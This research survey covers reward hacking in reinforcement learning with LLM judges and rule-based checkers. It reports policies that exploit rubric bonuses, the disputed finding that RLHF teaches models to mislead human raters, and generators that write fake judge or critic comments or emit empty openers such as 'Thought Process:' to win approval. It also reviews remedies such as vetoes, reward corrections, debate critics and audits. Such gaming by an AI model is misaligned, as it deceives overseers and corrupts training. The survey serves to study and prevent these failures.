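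Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately introduced biases by giving Qwen3-4B a bonus for one of four features: particular words, blessing phrases, praise of its own answer, or a fixed layout. They tested each feature on two sets of tasks. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478.

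The policy exploited features sooner if they were associated with good answers at the start. Wang and colleagues measured this association with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers and below 1 if less common. By step 116, the policy had exploited the three features with ratios between 0.91 and 1.09. Self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, and the policy didn't exploit it until steps 478 and 460. This order fits the idea of conditional advantage, though there were only six runs.

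The late cases are also a reason for some caution about the arithmetic results. Self-praise went with worse answers, much like "let me verify", and looked harmless for more than 400 steps. The runs with three-word phrases lasted at most 300 steps. The rewards and tasks were different, so this doesn't show that "let me verify" would have returned, but a run that showed no exploitation may have been too short to reveal it. Self-praise eventually did substantial damage. The model trained on medical tasks scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

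### Leaky tests that the policy did not exploit

A checker can accept the same wrong answers every time without the policy learning to exploit them. Zhang trained three small coding models on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Half the runs used the original tests, about three per task, which let many wrong programs through. The other half used about 100 extra tests per task.

For the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. On new tasks graded with the extra tests, the model trained on the original tests was only 0.20 points worse (90% confidence interval from 0.74 points worse to 0.42 points better). False positives did not become clearly more common during training in any of the three models, even when Zhang doubled the runs to 800 steps.

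The likely reason is that the errors had no common trigger. The word "python" earned a reward on every arithmetic problem, but a gap in one task's tests rewards only programs that go wrong in a particular way on that task, so the policy learns nothing it can use on other tasks. On the task with the largest persistent leak, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different, and the untrained models had already been producing most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the tests were selecting existing mistakes, and that the policies hadn't learned to exploit the gaps.

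The inflated reward also overstates how much bad code the tests accept. Zhang audited all 2,821 accepted programs that had failed the extra tests and found that only 47.6% were clearly wrong. Many of the others had failed because the extra tests were faulty or the requirements were unclear.

These results cover models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs. A larger model might learn a general pattern, such as that the tests rarely cover unusual inputs, and stop handling those inputs. On new tasks whose original tests were leaky, the main model did 1.6 points worse after training on the original tests. This hints at harm, but the other two models didn't clearly reproduce it.

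### Human judges, and a disputed result from 2024

People worried that models might learn to mislead their judges before LLM judges were used as rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then trains the policy on the reward model's scores. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing, using models that are now long out of date.

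They asked people to judge answers to questions about long texts, with three minutes for each, and programs, with ten minutes for each. The people judged output from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Their approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but the models' actual accuracy hardly changed. To compare false positive rates fairly, the researchers used only problems that the model got wrong both times:

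| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that the human judges wrote. In the programming experiment, the reward came from the two easiest tests, which stood in for human judgment because the participants mostly relied on simple tests.

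In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported that the code behind these numbers had major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but the table above is no longer good evidence of how much ordinary RLHF raises people's false positive rate.

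*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that approval can rise while honesty falls. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that received the top rating from evaluators rose sharply, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. However, this experiment measured the model's language rather than how often people accepted wrong answers, so it can't replace the disputed figures.

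## Ways to reduce or correct false endorsements

Letting a few judges on a panel veto an answer is one of the simplest remedies, but it leaves most false endorsements in place. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of their 14 judges rejected 19.2% of invalid feedback, and that letting any 4 judges veto raised this to only 30.9%. More effective remedies usually add information from outside the judge, such as correct labels for a sample of answers or a critic's objections.

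### Votes and vetoes

Majority voting can make a lenient judge more lenient. If a judge notices the flaw in a wrong answer less than half the time, the majority will usually accept that answer. The next table shows this for a judge that rejects 36% of wrong answers and 6% of correct ones, roughly the rates of Qwen3.5-35B when it saw only the code. The judge checks each answer five times with independent errors. In the last row, every objection goes to a second check that confirms 90% of real flaws and 20% of invented ones (both figures are hypothetical).

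| Rule | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 64% | 6% | 0.30 |
| Majority of five checks | 75% | 0.2% | 0.25 |
| Reject if any check objects | 11% | 27% | 0.63 |
| Reject if a second check confirms any objection | 14% | 6% | 0.80 |

Real errors are correlated, so extra checks would change both error rates by less than this.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) tested the rule in the third row on 300 items from IMO-GradingBench, a benchmark for grading olympiad proofs. A model checked each proof several times, and one reported error was enough to reject it. This improved the grading, and adding more checks improved it further, while majority voting was "basically ineffective". The paper argues that false rejections stay rare because models usually reason soundly before they point to a specific error. That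 may be true for proofs, but the code reviewers in the study by Jin and Chen often claimed that correct programs contained logic errors, so giving judges like those a veto would cause many false rejections.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) adds a confirmation step. Its method, OSVerify, looks for errors in the whole solution and in its parts, and rejects the solution only if an independent check confirms one of them. Each search includes the full problem and solution, because a correct step can look wrong out of context. The method also sets a limit on false rejections and uses solutions known to be valid to choose a threshold. This follows the Neyman–Pearson approach in statistics, which caps one error rate and then minimizes the other. This is useful for a reward judge because the developer can decide in advance how many correct answers it may wrongly reject.

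Jain and colleagues used different judges instead of repeated checks. Human experts had graded feedback from six models, and the researchers measured how closely a panel of judges estimated each model's share of valid feedback. A majority vote had a maximum error of 14.8 percentage points, not much better than the worst single judge's 17.6, partly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. After the researchers repaired most of these, the maximum error was 4.8 points for the majority vote and 2.8 points for a veto rule that rejected feedback when four judges objected. Missing verdicts hardly affected the veto because it counts only explicit objections. The researchers needed the human labels to find that four objections was the best threshold.

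The veto would work less well as a reward than the 2.8 points suggest. The veto panel accepted 69.1% of the invalid items and rejected 4.5% of the valid ones. On the 5,973 labelled items, those rates give about 313 false positives and 248 false negatives, which nearly cancel out in an average. The panel would therefore estimate that 93.5% of the feedback was valid, close to the true 92.4%. Its J is about 0.26, lower than the 0.37 of Gemini 2.5 Pro judging alone.

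A stricter veto that rejected an item after a single objection would still accept about a quarter of the invalid items, because no judge caught them. It could also reject up to 42% of the valid items, because the 14 judges unanimously recognized only 58% of them as valid.

### Correcting an average score

A developer who only wants to know how often a model is right can keep a lenient judge and correct for its errors. Let g be the true fraction of correct answers and P the fraction that the judge accepts. The judge accepts correct answers at the true positive rate (TPR) and wrong ones at the false positive rate, so:

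P = g·TPR + (1 − g)·FPR

Subtracting FPR from both sides gives P − FPR = g·(TPR − FPR), and therefore:

g = (P − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The denominator is Youden's J. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones, rates close to those of the typical judge of student feedback, and it accepts 93% of a new model's answers. Then the model's true accuracy is g = (0.93 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 0.18 / 0.21, or about 86%, seven points below the judge's acceptance rate.

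Dividing by a small J magnifies errors in P and the TPR. An error of one point in P moves g by almost five points. If P comes from 1,000 answers, its 95% margin of error is about 1.6 points, which adds a margin of 7.5 points to g. An error of one point in the TPR moves g by about four points, but the same error in the FPR moves it by only 0.7, because few of the answers are wrong. So when a model is usually right, the developer has to measure the judge's rate of false rejections very precisely, even though false endorsements are the larger problem.

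The formula also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new model as on the models used to measure them. This is doubtful, since Zhou and colleagues' judges caught far fewer of the wrong answers written by stronger models. If the true FPR in this example were 85% for the new model, the judge would accept about 94.4% of its answers, and the formula would give 93% instead of 86%. The correction is thus likely to overestimate the accuracy of a new model that is stronger than the old ones.

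Jain and colleagues make the same assumption but solve for many models at once. Their 14 judges graded 14 models, which gives 196 values of P. From these they estimate each model's share of valid feedback and two rates for each judge, 42 unknowns in all. A penalty keeps the estimates close to the human labels where these exist. Without any labels, the maximum error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model were enough to match the veto, and labels for five reduced the error to 1.2 points. The 1.2 figure is an average over tests that each left out one model, so it isn't quite comparable with the veto's maximum of 2.8 points over six models. Labelling the feedback from five models took about 200 hours of human work.

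None of this corrects individual rewards. In the example above, about 107 of every 930 accepted answers are wrong. The formula can be used to estimate that number but not to identify the wrong answers, so each would still earn the full reward in training.

### Correcting the gradient

The same algebra can be applied to each reward during training. El Mansouri and colleagues replace the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, with a corrected value:

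Corrected reward = (verdict − FPR) / J

With the rates above, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.19 and a rejected one gets −3.57. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect judge.

GRPO cancels this change because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also estimate the standard deviation the true rewards would have, and divide by that. In one of their three tests with GRPO, correcting only the rewards lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.8%, while the full correction raised it to 79.1%.

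Most of their experiments use Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They estimated the error rates on a fifth of the training problems. The table shows the accuracy of two small models on school maths (GSM8K) and programming problems (APPS) after training.

| Reward model and task | FPR / FNR | Policy | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM, maths | 2% / 39% | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
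| AceMath-7B-RM, maths | 2% / 39% | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, maths | 22% / 32% | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, maths | 22% / 32% | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, code | 53% / 23% | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, code | 53% / 23% | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The largest gain came with a reward model that hardly ever endorsed wrong answers, and the smallest gains came with the one that endorsed half of them. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ, but the table is better evidence that the method helps with false rejections than that it helps with false endorsements.

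It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from removing noise. In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, so it doesn't change which answers training favours within a group. Using a single J for the whole run has the same effect as taking larger steps and weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A developer could do both without knowing the error rates. In one test with artificial noise, training with the correction scored 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for training on perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization, but differences between runs could also explain this.

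Cai, Wang and Liu (2025) derive two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*. (A different team led by a Cai studied multimodal judges.) The backward correction makes rewards right on average but needs both the false positive and false negative rates, while the forward correction needs only the false negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, a developer can estimate that rate during training by sending about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects to a small model. When the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, this method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the two corrections added between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

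Both methods assume that errors are random, and an exploitable false positive violates this assumption. When a checker accepts any answer containing "python", the correction gives the made-up program output the same reward as a correct sum. The measured error rates also become outdated as the policy learns to use the word. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the reference answers were wrong in the same ways as the model's own mistakes, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. Nobody has tested either method against an exploitable false positive.

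### Better judges

The most direct improvement is to give the judge a trustworthy reference answer, where one exists. This cut GPT-4's failures from 14 to 3 in the small maths test by Zheng and colleagues. Most work on trained judges for mathematics starts with such a reference and tries to recover correct answers that a rule-based checker rejects.

TinyV calls a model with 1.5 billion parameters only when its rule-based check rejects an answer. It gained nearly three points and added 6% to the time per training step, but Gupta and Joshi note that its false positive rate is unreported. A judge used this way can only overturn rejections, so it cannot remove the rules' false endorsements and may add its own. To reduce false endorsements, the second check would have to examine the answers that the first one accepted.

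Greater judge accuracy on a fixed test set also improves training less than one might expect. xVerify, a trained judge, was far more accurate than the rule-based checker Math-Verify on the same answers, yet using it for rewards improved the policy by only 0.8 points. In another comparison that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge that works through a checklist was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies.

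A more direct way to reduce false endorsements is to train the judge on the tricks that fool it. Some judges approve answers that consist of a single symbol or an empty opener such as "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi report that such answers fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. In one training run, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

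One team searched for strings that a judge wrongly accepted, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, average false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuned judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But when the team searched again, it found new strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Another team trained its judge on solutions cut off after the opening lines and labelled as wrong. The known tricks then worked only 0.1% of the time, but the team did not train a policy against that judge. Gupta and Joshi do not report how many correct answers either kind of judge rejected.

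The type of judge may also matter. In tests by Huang and colleagues, judges that write out their reasoning were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, while judges that only return a score resisted them well.

### Training the policy against a critic

A developer can also train an opponent to point out the policy's errors to the judge, instead of repairing the judge beforehand. Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition-style maths problems. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The policy wrote a solution as the generator and argued against one as the critic. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The rewards did not depend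 on the answer key.

They compared debate with a baseline that had no critic and with training on the answer key itself.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). The 2.1-point difference is small, and the estimate rests on three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the answer key.

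With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This matters more than the two-point difference at the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks.

In the transcripts, the baseline generator exploited the judge by writing comments in the voice of the judge or of a critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did at 60%. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training. The generator trained with a critic didn't start writing these comments, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

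A weaker judge gained more from extra speeches. When the judge had to write fewer than fifty words and could not use hidden reasoning, accuracy fell least in debate with a rebuttal from the generator, more in debate without one, and most when the judge worked alone. With the rebuttal, the weaker judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge was in ordinary debate.

Critics can lead judges to reject correct answers. In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's experiments, the critic often conceded early in training that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, because it was rewarded only when the judge ruled against the generator. Without a limit on the length of critiques, the critic exploited the judge and the generator's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle error.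 The paper's main measure of the judge is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections and so doesn't show how many correct answers the judge rejected because of the critic.

Debate also slows training. The researchers had to quarter the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. But the critic adds no computation after training, because the developer uses only the generator's first answer.

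Whether the critic itself needs training is less clear. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) without training any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, scored how likely the proposer was to be right after each exchange. The group then simulated optimization by having each side pick its best-scoring option from a random draw. If n solutions are drawn from a pool of N, the one ranked r from the bottom wins with this probability:

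(r / N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) / N)ⁿ

With N = 50 and n = 10, the top-ranked solution wins 18% of the time. A larger n represents stronger optimization against the judge.

The experiment covered 28 questions in programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming questions, picking solutions by the judge's score alone raised their scores but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the decline in accuracy. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs, where giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate. Letting the critic pick its most damaging critique didn't measurably change the proposer's accuracy. The group doesn't regard this result as conclusive, because the estimates become noisier as the critic is optimized more.

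Brown-Cohen and Kenton found nearly the opposite in real training. In their preliminary experiments, fixed critics did no better than the judge alone, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the generator. The two results may be compatible. Picking among existing solutions to a single question can't produce a trick that works on every question, but training can. A policy that faces the same critic for long enough may learn what that critic overlooks, and a critic that keeps learning can adapt to this.

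### Auditing during training

A developer can't tell from the training record alone whether any of these remedies has worked. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for judges that accept every correct answer. The same judge could give the same verdicts in two worlds, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The rewards, updates and resulting policies would then also be the same, so no analysis of these records can distinguish the two worlds. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the records can guarantee fewer false endorsements without also losing correct answers.

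Someone has to audit accepted answers to find out which are wrong. Moya and colleagues add a second term to the training update to make the wrong answers found by audits less likely. Before adding this term, they remove the part of it that would slow the growth in accepted answers, so that probability moves from wrong accepted answers to correct ones.

One experiment tested audits of accepted answers by training Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to a rule. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong. After ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When every accepted answer was audited, 97.2% were correct, and when a quarter of them were audited, 95.2% were correct.

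This is a large effect, but the task had one obvious trick and the audits were always correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers also takes many labels. The arithmetic runs by Egashira and colleagues each produced 128,000 answers, so it could take up to 32,000 labels per run. In those experiments, according to Gupta and Joshi, replacing the faulty checker with a correct one at every tenth step meant that learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau. Preventing a collapse required the correct checker at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the rewarded word.

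Audits that only measure the judge need far fewer labels. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both of the judge's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, along with a trusted score beside the training reward. To measure a false positive rate of 33% to within five points, a developer needs about 340 wrong answers. If the policy is right 74% of the time, the developer must label about 1,300 answers to find them. Labelling only accepted answers takes less work, but it measures reward precision and not the false positive rate.

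Rad and colleagues advise measuring J early, because more training can't help if J is zero or negative. One early measurement isn't enough, because a policy can quickly pick up an exploitable feature. A developer could label a small batch at regular intervals and check for a growing gap between the judge's acceptances and the labels, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Audits can also show what to repair. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's study of leaky tests, 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict which tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives.

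Elasky and colleagues propose testing their two conditions before adding a critic. The developer has the judge and the critic grade the same labelled answers, compares their macro-F1, and reads some verdicts to see whether the judge does its own checking. The conditions are based on only five pairings of models. The developer can also run the judge on the labelled answers with the critic's statement included and count both kinds of error directly. This takes one more verdict per answer and doesn't depend on the conditions being right. Both tests measure the critic as it is before training. If training then rewards the critic for winning, it may stop conceding, as happened in Brown-Cohen and Kenton's experiments, and the developer would have to repeat the comparison.
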